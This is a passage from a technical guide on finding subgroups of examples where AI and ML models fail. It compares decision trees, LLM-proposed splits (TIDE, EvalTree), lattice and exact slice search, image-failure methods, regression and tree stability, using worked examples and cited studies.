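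The benchmark can also be wrong. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, November 2026) tested twelve models on mathematics problems in eleven languages. All twelve scored 0% on two problems in Bengali and Chinese. In the English version, a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and the reference answer is that 89% of the puppies have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", which changes the correct answer to 11%. The Bengali responses gave 11%, and the grader marked them wrong.

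A tree that split these results by language would produce a leaf with a 100% error rate. The leaf would reappear with other models, and a better judge would not remove it, because the responses do differ from the reference answer. Beesetty found the mistake by reading the questions on which native speakers and the judge disagreed most. An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation had missed it because the translation still contained every number. The same comparison caught a Chinese translation that changed the answer to another problem from 40 vacant apartments to 500.

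### Outcomes that record the type of failure

An evaluator may want the tree to predict what kind of mistake the model makes. This is harder than predicting whether an answer is correct, because the labels can be less reliable. In Beesetty's study, the judge, Claude Sonnet 5 (since replaced by a newer version), looked for "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers checked 179 responses. They agreed closely with the judge on whether the answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On whether a failure was a collapse, kappa was only 0.09.

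Two groups of native speakers agreed with each other at 0.66, so the category was not too vague to label. When Beesetty gave the same judge model the instructions written for people, its agreement with the two groups rose to 0.54 and 0.64. The original prompt therefore caused much of the judge's earlier disagreement with them, and a tree fitted to the original labels would have partly described that prompt.

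Half of the failures also fit more than one category. Beesetty's program tested the categories in a fixed order and kept the first match, so the share of failures classed as collapse could range from 26% to 76% depending on the order. A separate yes-or-no column for each category would avoid this arbitrary choice.

### Letting a language model propose the splits

The methods so far require the evaluator to choose the covariates before fitting the tree. In October 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, described a way to create them as the tree grows. At each group, TIDE works as follows:

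1. A language model reads the questions and reference answers and proposes ten ways to divide them into two to five groups. It never sees the tested models' responses or scores.
2. In a separate step, the language model assigns every question to one group under each proposal.
3. The program uses the recorded scores to choose the best proposal, then repeats the process inside each new group.

The program rewards two kinds of improvement. The first is the gain within models:

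within gain = V(whole group) − weighted average of V(new groups)

V is the variance of a model's scores across questions, averaged over all the tested models, and larger groups get more weight. For one model with pass/fail scores, this is CART's saving divided by the number of examples. The second is the gain between models:

between gain = weighted average of D(new groups) − D(whole group)

D is the variance of the models' average scores, so this gain is large when a split reveals questions on which some models do much better than others. The program combines the two and penalises uneven splits:

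G = α × within gain + (1 − α) × between gain

balance = size of the smallest new group / average size of the new groups

split score = G × balance^β

By default, α is 0.5 and β is 1. For the invented assistant, splitting by length has a within gain of 0.0133 and a balance of 0.5, because the smaller group has 250 questions and the average group has 500. Splitting by language has a within gain of 0.0043 and a balance of 0.6, so length still scores higher. However, TIDE's default settings also require at least 100 questions in each new group, which would rule out the assistant's worst leaf, the 80 long non-English questions.

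Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, as well as Grok 4.20, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. They took 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension and social bias. They built each tree on half of the questions and measured the results on the other half.

They reported two measures. Weak-leaf drop is the model's overall accuracy minus its accuracy in the leaves identified as weak. Rank consistency is the correlation between how the two halves of the data order the weak leaves from worst to best. To find out which parts of the method mattered, they changed how the program chose among the same proposals:

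| Version | Rank consistency | Weak-leaf drop |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full TIDE | 0.94 | 13.59 |
| Random choice of proposal | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| No balance term | 0.55 | 5.38 |
| No within gain | 0.93 | 1.30 |
| No between gain | 0.83 | 3.79 |

This is good evidence for using recorded scores to choose the splits, because plausible proposals alone produced groups barely harder than average. The within gain was essential. Removing the balance term made the order of the leaves much less repeatable, probably because small leaves have noisy error rates.

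Rank consistency is weaker evidence than it appears, because random choice scored almost as well. Many of the correlations in the main results are exactly 0.80, 0.90 or 1.00, which suggests that they compare only a handful of leaves. With four leaves, one random ordering in six would score at least 0.80. The transfer between benchmarks is stronger evidence. Trees built on MMLU-Pro, the academic benchmark, also found weak groups in the related benchmark MMLU, and trees built on MMLU found them in MMLU-Pro. All five models scored 1.6 to 11.7 points lower in those groups.

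### Does TIDE ignore questions that every model fails?

Chen and colleagues state that the gain stays near zero when every model fails the same questions, so TIDE separates a model's particular weaknesses from questions that are simply hard. Their formulas do not support this. Suppose that five models each fail 10% of 900 questions, and a proposed split would isolate another 100. The table compares two possibilities for those 100 questions:

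| | All five models fail all 100 | One model fails all 100, the others fail 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Within gain | 0.073 | 0.015 |
| Between gain | 0 | 0.012 |
| G | 0.036 | 0.013 |
| Split score | 0.0073 | 0.0026 |

The split that isolates the questions everyone fails scores almost three times as high as the other, and both scores exceed TIDE's minimum of 0.001. The statement is true only after the split, because dividing 100 questions that everyone fails cannot reduce the variance further.

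TIDE filters out these questions later, when it reports results. With several models, it reports only groups where the gap between the best and worst model is unusually large. This can omit a leaf that every model fails, which may be the most important one, so an evaluator looking for failures should read the whole tree.

### How large are the groups behind TIDE's main findings?

The main example in *TIDE* compares Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4, which differ by only one point overall on MMLU-Pro but by much more in individual leaves. Chen and colleagues do not give the leaf sizes, but the percentages narrow down the possibilities:

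| Leaf | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Smallest leaf that fits | Gap at that size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Microeconomics | 100% | 83.3% | 6 questions | 1 question |
| Contract law | 77.8% | 88.9% | 9 questions | 1 question |
| Anatomy | 81.0% | 61.9% | 21 questions | 4 questions |

The small leaf sizes are more likely, but larger leaves could give the same percentages. For anatomy, the only other sizes below 100 that fit are 42, 63 and 84. Three large leaves would be unlikely to produce such simple fractions. The stated minimum of 100 questions per group suggests larger leaves, but it cannot have applied throughout, because one published tree has 31 leaves from 1,500 questions, an average of 48.

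If the anatomy leaf has 21 questions, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 60% to 92% for Claude and 41% to 79% for GPT. Because both models answered the same questions, the best evidence comes from those that only one of them got right. The strongest case for a real difference would be four questions that only Claude got right and none that only GPT did, but two equally good models would split four such questions at least that unevenly one time in eight. The leaf also has the largest gap among those compared, so the selection effect exaggerates the difference. The microeconomics and contract law gaps could each depend on a single question, which is not enough to conclude anything about either subject.

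Some larger gaps raise doubts about the scoring. In the tree for BBH, the reasoning benchmark, two models differ by 85 points on a leaf of date questions, such as finding tomorrow's date when today is April 10. A frontier model is unlikely to be that bad at simple dates, so a problem with the answer format or the scoring program seems more likely. Someone should read the responses before calling the gap a weakness in the model.

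The leaf descriptions need checking too. In another TIDE tree, the example question for the group on physical, chemical and biological systems is about the fictional detective Father Brown. The language model has to put every question in a group, so it can misplace questions that fit none of the descriptions.

### Grouping questions by meaning first

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the tree without using scores. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, and a second model converts the description into an embedding. A clustering program then groups similar skills and repeatedly divides each group until every leaf contains a single question. A language model names each larger group by summarising the skills inside it.

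EvalTree uses the tested model's results only at this point. Starting at the top of the tree, it tests whether each group's accuracy is significantly below a chosen limit. It reports a group as a weakness if the group and all its sufficiently large subgroups are significantly below that limit. This prevents it from reporting "algebra" as a weakness when the model does poorly only on abstract algebra. In one example, GPT-4o mini, which newer models have replaced, scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that needed trigonometry.

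EvalTree forms its groups without using the scores, so it can use the same tree for every model and cannot draw a group's boundaries around chance failures. It can still pick out groups on which a model did badly by chance, because it runs many tests without correcting for their number, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. The larger drawback is that questions with similar meanings may not have similar error rates. If a model fails mainly on long questions, EvalTree may spread those failures over dozens of subjects.

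Chen and colleagues found a larger weak-leaf drop with TIDE than with EvalTree in 19 of 20 comparisons, but this measure favours TIDE because they designed it to separate questions by score. Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree in a more practical way, by generating new training data for the weaknesses it had found. A model trained on this data improved its MATH accuracy 2.5 times as much as one trained on general mathematics data.

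### Covariates for images

Images have no ready-made columns either. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Sahil Singla and colleagues used the internal features of a robust neural network as covariates. A robust network is trained to resist small changes designed to fool it, and people can usually recognise what its features respond to more easily than those of an ordinary network. The network being tested can be a different one, in which case the features only describe the images.

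The researchers analysed one image class at a time. They recorded the robust network's features for each image, kept the 20 that gave the most information about failure, and fitted a tree with at most three levels. To interpret a split, they looked at the images with the highest values for its feature, heatmaps showing which parts of those images mattered, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the feature.

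This explains feature 1634, which defined the leaf with a 31.8% error rate described earlier. The feature responds to dog collars, and the leaf contains images that the network classified as Rhodesian Ridgebacks but in which the feature was weak. The network also failed on 30.9% of purses overall but on 41.8% of those where a feature for buckles was weak, and the failures in that group made up 64% of its failures on purses.

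The researchers also looked for classes in which at least one leaf contained more than 20% of the class's failures and had an error rate more than ten points above the class average. With three-level trees, they found such a leaf in 90% of classes when they grouped images by true label, and in 65% when they grouped them by the network's prediction. Both figures would probably be lower on new images, because the researchers found the leaves and measured their error rates on the same training images. They used the training set because it had about 1,300 images per class, compared with 50 in the validation set.

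Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft then tried to interpret trees for two classes each. Ten could describe the features for both classes, and the other four for only one. Some of the difficult features combined unrelated things, such as sky and wires, so it was unclear what a split on one of them meant, even though its threshold was clear.

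## How do trees compare with other ways of searching for failure subgroups?

The leaves of a tree never overlap, and each is defined by every split above it, so a problem that spans both sides of a split is divided among several leaves. Other methods allow groups to overlap or don't define them by explicit conditions, and they find some groups that a tree misses.

### What a partition hides

The invented assistant's three-leaf tree has no single leaf for non-English questions, although they account for 45% of the failures. The tree splits on length first, which divides the 300 non-English questions between two leaves. The 80 long ones have their own leaf, and the 220 short ones share a leaf with 530 short English questions. That shared leaf has the lowest error rate in the tree, 13.3%, but contains 42 of the 90 non-English failures.

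Another split would not solve this. If the tree also divided the short questions by language, the short non-English leaf would have an error rate of 19.1%, just below the overall 20%. Someone looking for leaves with above-average error rates would miss it, although these questions fail 1.7 times as often as short English ones. To find the broad problem, a reader has to notice that two leaves on different branches share a condition, and then add up their counts.

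Chung and colleagues describe the same limits in general terms. Once a tree first splits on one covariate, it has trouble finding groups defined only by another. If two problem groups overlap, the tree finds at most one of them. TIDE and EvalTree also have this limitation because they put each question on a single branch.

A leaf can also mix unrelated problems. *Accelerating System-Level Debug Using Rule Learning and Subgroup Discovery Techniques*, a 2022 paper on finding the causes of failed system tests, points out that a tree is built only to separate failures from passes. If two kinds of failure with different causes are both common in the same leaf, splitting them apart does not improve that separation.

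### Searching combinations level by level

Slice Finder's main alternative to a tree is lattice search. It first checks every group defined by one condition, such as "non-English", then groups defined by two, and so on. For each group it calculates an effect size:

effect size = √2 × (average loss in the group − average loss elsewhere) / √(variance in the group + variance elsewhere)

It reports a group if the effect size reaches a chosen minimum and the difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. It then adds conditions only to groups that did not qualify, because it treats narrower versions of a reported group as redundant.

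With pass/fail outcomes, the effect size is 0.63 for the assistant's long questions, 0.35 for its non-English questions and 1.00 for questions that are both. The report therefore depends heavily on the minimum:

| Minimum effect size | Groups reported |
|---:|---|
| 0.3 | Non-English; long |
| 0.4 | Long |
| 0.7 | Long and non-English |

With the minimum set to 0.3, lattice search finds the broad language problem that the tree doesn't show. But it finds the group with a 60% error rate only when the minimum is too high for either broader group to meet.

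Lattice search also needs numeric covariates to be split into fixed ranges first. If an evaluator sorted the assistant's questions by length into ten equal ranges, the 250 questions over 800 words would fill the top two ranges and half of the third. The search would then report neighbouring ranges as separate groups, whereas a tree would find the single cut at 800.

### How Slice Finder's tree and lattice compared

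In experiments published in 2018 and 2019, Chung and colleagues compared lattice search, a CART tree and k-means clustering, which groups examples with similar covariates without using their outcomes. They first created known problems by picking random groups, some overlapping, and flipping each label in them with 50% probability. Lattice search identified the affected examples most accurately, followed by the tree, with clustering well behind. This test suited lattice search, which looks for overlapping combinations of this kind.

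They then searched the errors of random forest classifiers on two real datasets for groups with an effect size of at least 0.4. On 30,000 census records, the tree and the lattice each found ten such groups. On 984 card transactions, half of them fraudulent, the tree found only seven because its leaves became too small to split. The clusters had an average effect size of about zero, so similar examples did not necessarily fail together.

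The first five groups from the census data show the difference in practice:

| Lattice search | People | Tree | People |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Married | 14,065 | Married | 14,065 |
| Husband | 12,463 | Four conditions | 7 |
| Wife | 1,406 | Five conditions | 855 |
| Capital gain of 3,103 | 94 | Five conditions | 5 |
| Capital gain of 4,386 | 67 | Six conditions | 101 |

After the first group, every description from the tree begins with "not married". The lattice descriptions are much shorter, but they don't describe five separate problems, because nearly all of the 13,869 husbands and wives are presumably also in the married group.

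The comparison slightly disadvantages the tree because, for this part of the study, Chung and colleagues assumed that every group was statistically significant. A sensible minimum leaf size would have ruled out groups of five and seven people.

*Divisi*, a 2025 paper on a tool for exploring subgroups, notes that classification methods can avoid some of the computation that lattice search requires. In Chung and colleagues' tests, the decision tree was faster than lattice search when they asked for fewer than five groups, but slower when they asked for more, until the number reached about 70.

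### Exact search with SliceLine

Slice Finder's rule against narrower groups can hide the worst failures, as Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, also observe. They drop the rule and rank all groups by one score that rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

score = α × (group error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (number of examples / group size − 1)

With α at 0.95, the value used in most experiments, the assistant's long non-English questions score 1.33, its long questions 0.80 and its non-English questions 0.36. The results list all three, worst first.

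If α is set to 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm call balanced, SliceLine would return nothing. It reports only groups with positive scores, and no group can score above zero at this setting. The formula reduces to half of (number of examples / group size) × (error coverage − 1), and error coverage cannot exceed 100%.

SliceLine doesn't have to check every combination of conditions, because adding a condition can only remove examples from a group. A group's size and number of failures are therefore upper limits for every narrower group inside it. If the best score possible within those limits is too low, the search skips all the narrower groups. At α = 0.95, a group needs more than 5.3% of all failures to score above zero, so the search can ignore every combination within a set of the assistant's questions that has ten or fewer of the 200 failures.

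This kind of pruning keeps all of the top groups. On 2.5 million US census records with 378 covariate values, SliceLine evaluated 12,021 groups with two conditions and 27,288 of the millions of possible groups with three. On this dataset and two others, however, many covariates were correlated or common enough that Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions. The search is therefore guaranteed to find the top groups only among those within that limit.

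*AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) gives up the guarantee in order to reduce computation. It first adds conditions to the groups that came closest to statistical significance. On one dataset it found 302 significant groups after examining 15,114 candidates, while an exhaustive search found 317 among 30,000. It also works with AUC, which Slice Finder and SliceLine do not support.

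*Measurement Under Selection* (June 2026) applied SliceLine to language-model evaluations. In a controlled test, one group defined by two conditions had an error rate of 88%, and adding a third condition raised it to 95%. On the long-document benchmark LongBench v2, a group defined by three conditions had an error rate of 93%. The paper treats these groups as candidates rather than confirmed findings, and warns that a long description is not evidence that each condition in it contributes to the errors.

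### Searching for unusual AUC

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches combinations of conditions for groups in which a classifier is unusually bad at ranking positive examples above negative ones. To score a group, it subtracts the group's AUC from the overall AUC and multiplies the difference by two optional weights. One weight favours large groups, and the other favours groups with similar numbers of positives and negatives.

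Without the weights, the top five groups in a census dataset averaged 25 members, barely above the minimum of 20, and only one was statistically significant. The full method uses the weights and also penalises a group that adds little to a broader one. Its top five groups averaged 6,753 members, and 99 of its top 100 were significant.

SubROC skips combinations that cannot beat the best groups found so far, but AUC makes this difficult. If a group contains one wrongly ranked pair, that pair alone has an AUC of 0, so the search can rarely rule out a terrible subgroup within it. Skipping combinations sped up the AUC search most in the unweighted setting, which tends to find tiny groups, cutting the time from about 20 hours to 12 minutes. With full weights, it made the search on the same data 6.4 times as fast.

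Siegl and colleagues also reversed a classifier's scores for 54 people, which lowered the group's AUC from 0.90 to 0.10. The weighted search ranked this group at the top, but the unweighted search missed it. Overlap remained a problem on the same dataset, where pairs of the top five groups shared an average of 61% of their combined members.

### Shortening the list with rule sets

An exhaustive search can produce more groups than anyone could investigate. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) ran Slice Finder on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Slice Finder examined 34,716 combinations of up to two patient characteristics and flagged 748, many of which covered largely the same patients.

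Their own method, AFISP, found 13 subgroups. It first finds the 10% of patients for whom the model performs worst. It then grows a random forest to distinguish these patients from the rest, and extracts the conditions that recur across many of the forest's trees. Each set of conditions becomes a rule such as "anaemia and nonspecific lung disease". The model's AUC was 0.81 for the 562 patients who matched that rule, compared with 0.986 overall.

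Zhang and colleagues note that combining many trees into a forest often improves on a single tree, but the resulting forest no longer outputs subgroups. Extracting rules from the forest recovers readable subgroups and allows them to overlap. *iSEA*, a 2022 paper on errors in text models, uses a forest to choose which features are worth including in a rule.

The 13 rules still overlap. One covers 1,137 patients with acute respiratory failure, and another covers the 1,095 of them who did not have bronchitis. The shorter list may also miss more problem groups. In 50 simulations with one artificial problem group, Slice Finder found the group 49 times and AFISP found it 43 times. The paper reports these results as 94.6% and 83.4%, which are the midpoints of the confidence intervals for those counts.

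### Grouping images without a table

All of these searches need readable covariates, which images usually lack. Domino, a method from 2022, embeds images and text in the same space, then looks for clusters of images that are similar in content, correct label and model prediction. It describes each cluster with the nearest piece of text. On ResNet18, a now outdated image classifier, it suggested problems with racing cars and photographs taken inside cars.

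Failure subgroups are hard to find. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* reports a test of its method, Domino, on 1,235 groups in which the researchers had deliberately made classifiers perform badly. Domino identified 36% of the groups, and its description exactly matched the group's name in 35% of settings. A plausible description is therefore a reason to look at the images, and finding no groups is weak evidence that a model has none.

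*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that first predicts readable concepts, such as a bird's size, and then bases its answer on them. It selects the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, clusters the misclassified images by those concepts, and uses the most influential concepts as keywords. To test the method, the researchers checked the ten most typical images in the cluster that best matched each known problem. On bird photographs, 83% of these images belonged to the right group, compared with 62% for Domino. CB-SLICE requires a model built around labelled concepts, and most systems are not built that way.

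CB-SLICE also doesn't give an error rate, because it clusters only failures. Land birds against water are a known problem in the bird photographs, for example, but the model classified about 80% of them correctly. To get the error rate, an evaluator has to go back and count the passes.

Clusters and lists of concepts can miss problems that depend on how objects relate to each other. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose descriptions of possible failures and a vision model to score how well each object fits them. It keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit improves.

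### Regression and pooling

In a regression, the evaluator names the covariates and estimates how much each one changes the error rate. This measures groups the evaluator has specified rather than searching for them. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to groups defined by several attributes at once.

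For the invented assistant, a linear regression on length and language estimates that non-English questions fail 13.7 percentage points more often than English questions in the same length group. The tree leaves out this broad result. But the regression gives language the same effect for short and long questions, so it puts the error rate for long non-English questions at 49% instead of 60%. An interaction term, which lets the effect of language depend on length, corrects this if the evaluator thinks to include it.

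When there are many small groups, a hierarchical regression can also pool information between them. It pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for small groups. Suppose this has the same effect as adding 20 questions to each group, with the overall error rate of 20%. The estimated error rate for a group with 6 failures in 10 questions would drop from 60% to 33%, while the estimate for the long non-English questions, with 48 failures in 80, would drop from 60% to 52%. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends pooling in language-model evaluations for this reason, particularly when sample sizes are uneven.

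*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) explains that standard corrections for multiple comparisons set a stricter threshold or widen the interval but don't change the estimated error rate. Pooling adjusts that estimate, but it makes a small group with a truly high error rate look better than it is.

### When to use a tree

| Method | Can groups overlap? | Description | Candidates examined |
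|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | No | Conditions on the path | Every cut within each current group |
| Slice Finder's lattice | Yes | Short list of conditions | 34,716 in the hospital data |
| SliceLine | Yes | Short list of conditions | 39,309 with two or three conditions in the US census data |
| SubROC | Yes | Short list of conditions | All up to a set length, except those it can rule out |
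| AFISP | Yes | Rules of up to three conditions | Rules that recur in a random forest |
| Domino | Partly, through graded membership | Generated text | A chosen number of clusters |
| CB-SLICE | Partly, through graded membership | Concept keywords | A chosen number of clusters of failures |
| Regression | Yes | Named covariates | Those the evaluator specifies |

A tree is the better choice when the covariates are readable, nobody knows which of them interact, and the evaluator wants a short list of subgroups in which each failure appears only once. A team can then assign each leaf to a different person without two people investigating the same failures. Trees are especially useful with numeric covariates, because fitting the tree sets the thresholds automatically.

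A decision tree is a poor choice for deciding whether a system serves a particular group badly. An evaluator with a specific language in mind should calculate the system's error rate in that language directly, or use a regression if other covariates might explain the gap. SliceLine or lattice search is safer when it is important not to miss overlapping problems, provided someone has time to sort through the duplicates. A method like Domino is better for images without useful labels, and pooling is better for a large number of small groups.

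An evaluator who chooses a tree can remove much of its main weakness with little extra work by listing, beside the tree, the error rate for each value of each covariate. For the invented assistant, that list would include the 30% error rate on non-English questions.

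## How much do the splits change when the data change slightly?

Changing the outcomes of one or two examples can move a tree's threshold, and a new sample of the same kind can also change which covariates it splits on. In *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, Breiman (1996) calls a method unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the models it produces, and he lists CART among the unstable methods.

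Unstable splits put people off using trees. Turney (1995), in *Technical Note: Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, describes using decision trees to predict low yield in a factory. Different batches of data from the same process produced radically different trees, and the engineers lost confidence in them even when their predictions were highly accurate.

### Near ties between splits

The simplest cause is a near tie. The invented assistant's tree first split the questions at 800 words, but a cut at 700 words would have done almost as well:

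| | Cut at 700 words | Cut at 800 words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Long questions | 300 | 250 |
| Failed | 112 | 100 |
| Error rate | 37.3% | 40.0% |
| Saving | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Saving if two more questions of 700 to 800 words had failed | 13.6 | 13.1 |

The two cuts differ only in where they put the 50 questions between 700 and 800 words. The assistant failed 12 of these. If it had failed two more, the tree would have cut at 700 words instead of 800, and the error rate of the long group would have been 38% instead of 40%. An evaluator would still have concluded that the assistant fails far more often on long questions.

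One more failure would have put the 700-word threshold ahead, by 13.23 to 13.20. If the evaluator replaced those 50 questions with 50 new ones that had the same underlying error rate of 24%, there would be about a 40% chance of at least 13 failures, which would be enough to move the split to 700 words.

The choice of covariate is much more stable. Even if 22 failures moved from long questions to short ones and the results by language stayed the same, the split by language would score only slightly better than the cut at 800 words.

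A split's threshold is more stable when the outcome jumps at one value of a covariate than when it changes steadily. In *A Toolkit for Stability Assessment of Tree-Based Learners*, Philipp, Zeileis and Strobl (2016) simulated 500 observations in which the outcome either jumped at the middle of a covariate's range or rose steadily across it. They refitted the tree to many resampled versions of the data. Most of the trees split at the jump when there was one, but the thresholds were scattered over almost the whole range when the outcome rose steadily.

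A threshold that stays about the same across refitted trees is a clue to the cause of the failures. If the assistant's software dropped everything after the 800th word, the failure rate would jump at that length, and most refitted trees would split close to 800 words. If questions just get gradually harder as they get longer, a tree may still split at 800 words even though nothing in particular changes there.

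### Many trees that fit almost equally well

A tree with several splits can have a near tie at each one. Five similarly good options at each of three splits would give 125 trees. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (Rayegan, Li and Menzies, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the number of near-optimal small trees can be exponentially large, and that noisy labels help explain why such sets tend to be large. A language model that grades responses unreliably would add label noise.

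In an experiment published in July 2026, Rayegan and colleagues also fitted 20 trees to each of 127 software-engineering datasets, using a different random seed each time. With better settings, all 20 trees made similar predictions on 1,740 of the 12,700 test cases, up from 364. The covariates in the trees remained about as varied.

They conclude that differences in tree structure do not need fixing, because users care about the recommendations. This makes sense for finding a good software configuration, but it is less convincing for error analysis, where the description of the subgroup is the main result. A team told that the assistant fails on long questions will investigate something different from a team told that it fails on questions with tables. The low agreement also does not predict how much trees would agree in a typical evaluation, because each tree learned from only 20 or 50 labelled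 examples.

### Correlated covariates

When two covariates carry nearly the same information, a small change in the data can affect which one the tree splits on. If the assistant's table also recorded the number of characters in each question, replacing a handful of examples could switch the split from words to characters. The description would change, but the groups would be nearly the same.

The substitute can also be misleading. Philipp and colleagues repeatedly refitted a tree to records of the Titanic's passengers and found that some of the refitted trees split on the port of boarding, although the original tree did not. They suggest that the port sometimes stood in for ticket class, since most third-class passengers boarded at Southampton. Someone who saw only one of those trees might look for an explanation in the port rather than in ticket class.

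### How an early change affects later splits

The algorithm searches each new group separately, so a different first split changes the data available for every later split. Strobl, Malley and Tutz (2009), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning*, fitted trees to four resampled versions of a small dataset about whether young people intend to smoke. All four trees split first on whether the person had friends who smoked. After that, one tree split on age and alcohol use, one on age alone, one on whether the person had lied to their parents, and one did not split again.

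The invented assistant's tree would also change if it split on language first. Splitting the two language groups by length at 800 words would then save 9.8 and 5.0, both above the same minimum of 2, so the tree would have four leaves instead of three. The 220 short non-English questions would get their own leaf, but the worst leaf would still be the 80 long non-English questions.

The two language groups would probably get different length thresholds. Strobl and colleagues point out that a tree is extremely unlikely to choose exactly the same threshold in two branches, even if the variable has the same effect in both. Thresholds of 760 words for non-English questions and 840 for English ones would therefore be weak evidence that length affects the two groups differently.

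Two trees that look different can contain the same groups. If the length-first tree split its short questions by language as well, it would have the same four leaves as the language-first tree. Philipp and colleagues therefore recommend checking how stable the individual splits are instead of comparing whole tree diagrams.

### Measuring stability by refitting the tree

An evaluator can estimate how much a tree would change by refitting it to several hundred resampled versions of the data. For a dataset of 1,000 examples, a bootstrap sample draws 1,000 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. A subsample draws fewer examples and never repeats one. The repeats in a bootstrap sample can make chance patterns look stronger, which leads trees to split on irrelevant covariates more often. The R package *stablelearner* (Philipp, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) can check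 how much the covariates and thresholds vary across the refitted trees.

**Which covariates the tree uses.** Selection frequency is the share of refitted trees that split on a covariate at least once. Philipp and colleagues calculated it for 500 bootstrap samples of the Titanic data, with survival as the outcome:

| Covariate | Selection frequency | In the original tree? |
|---|---:|---|
| Gender | 100% | Yes |
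| Ticket class | 100% | Yes |
| Age | 99% | Yes |
| Fare | 92% | Yes |
| Siblings or spouses aboard | 79% | Yes |
| Port of boarding | 56% | No |
| Parents or children aboard | 38% | No |

An important covariate can have a low frequency. If half of the assistant's refitted trees split on word count and half on character count, each would have a frequency of 50%, even though every tree split on length. A high frequency can also be misleading if the method favours covariates with many possible cuts, as CART does.

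For a numeric covariate, the evaluator can plot a histogram of the thresholds from all the refitted trees. A single figure such as the standard deviation can hide multiple clusters. Philipp and colleagues found three peaks for fare, two of which matched cuts in the original tree. Almost every tree split on age, but the thresholds covered the whole age range. The original tree cut age at 4 and 54, while one refitted tree cut it at 4 and 36. These results support the conclusion that age mattered for survival, but not that survival changed at age 54.

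**Which examples end up together.** The evaluator can run the original examples through two trees and look at every possible pair. The trees group a pair alike if both put it in the same leaf or both separate it:

share grouped alike = 1 − (pairs together in one tree but apart in the other) / (all pairs)

Moving the assistant's first cut from 800 to 700 words changes the grouping of 47,500 of the 499,500 pairs, so the two splits group 90% of pairs alike. That is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because even a tree with no splits would group 62% of pairs the same way as the 800-word cut.

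The measure also gives large leaves a lot of influence. The assistant's three-leaf tree and the four-leaf tree that splits first on language have the same worst leaf, but they group only 77% of pairs alike because the four-leaf tree divides the 750 short questions. An evaluator who mainly cares about one leaf should check that leaf separately.

*Using Decision Trees for Interpretable Supervised Clustering* (2023) measures a group's stability by comparing its members in the original tree with those of the group found in a resampled dataset. Its main group of Titanic passengers scored about 90% to 98% on this comparison. For the assistant's long questions, one simple measure is the number of questions in the group under both cuts divided by the number in the group under either cut, which is 250 out of 300, or 83%.

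When a team is planning an investigation, the covariates the tree splits on and the items in the worst leaf usually matter more than the exact threshold. The threshold becomes important if the team wants to use it as a rule, for example by sending every question over 800 words to a human reviewer.

### How often do trees recover the true subgroups?

Refitting shows whether the result changes, but not whether it is right. To test that, Zhang and colleagues simulated data with known subgroups. For each setting, they drew 1,000 new datasets of 1,000 observations and used squared error as the outcome. They compared CART with two versions of their own method based on s, one pruned by cross-validated prediction error and the other with the penalty of 4 per split:

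| | CART | s, pruned by prediction error | s, penalty of 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **No true subgroups** | | | |
| Made a split anyway | 4.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| **Two subgroups** | | | |
| Recovered the tree | 91.3% | 86.4% | 95.7% |
| **Four subgroups** | | | |
| Recovered the tree | 4.3% | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Avoided irrelevant covariates | 69.2% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
| Pairs grouped as in the true tree | 77% | 78% | 49% |
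| **Four subgroups, correlated covariates** | | | |
| Recovered the tree | 3.7% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Avoided irrelevant covariates | 67.6% | 50.2% | 92.4% |
| Pairs grouped as in the true tree | 77% | 77% | 51% |

The recovery rates are low even though Zhang and colleagues did not check the trees' thresholds. They counted a tree as correct if it used the right covariates and had the right number of leaves.

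The two-subgroup and four-subgroup results differ largely because the patterns differ in strength. In the two-subgroup setting, the average squared error in one group was 2.25 times that in the other, and the relevant covariate had only one possible cut. In the four-subgroup settings, the formulas imply average errors of 4, 5, 5 and 8. To recover all four groups, the tree has to separate a group averaging 4 from one averaging 5, using about 500 observations. The estimated difference has a standard error of nearly 0.6, so it will often look too weak to justify a split.

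Most of CART's mistakes were missed splits. In the first four-subgroup setting, 65% of its trees used no irrelevant covariates but made too few splits, while another 31% split on an irrelevant covariate or split too many times. The 77% of pairs grouped correctly is also close to the 75% that a tree with only one of the correct splits would get, since the four groups are about the same size.

These results suggest that an evaluator can be reasonably confident in a strong first split but should not treat a tree as a complete list of the subgroups. The 3% to 7% chance of being right applies to trees grown on the simulated pattern, not to every tree with four leaves. The invented assistant's pattern is stronger, with error rates that range from 13% to 60%.

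### Different results from the same data

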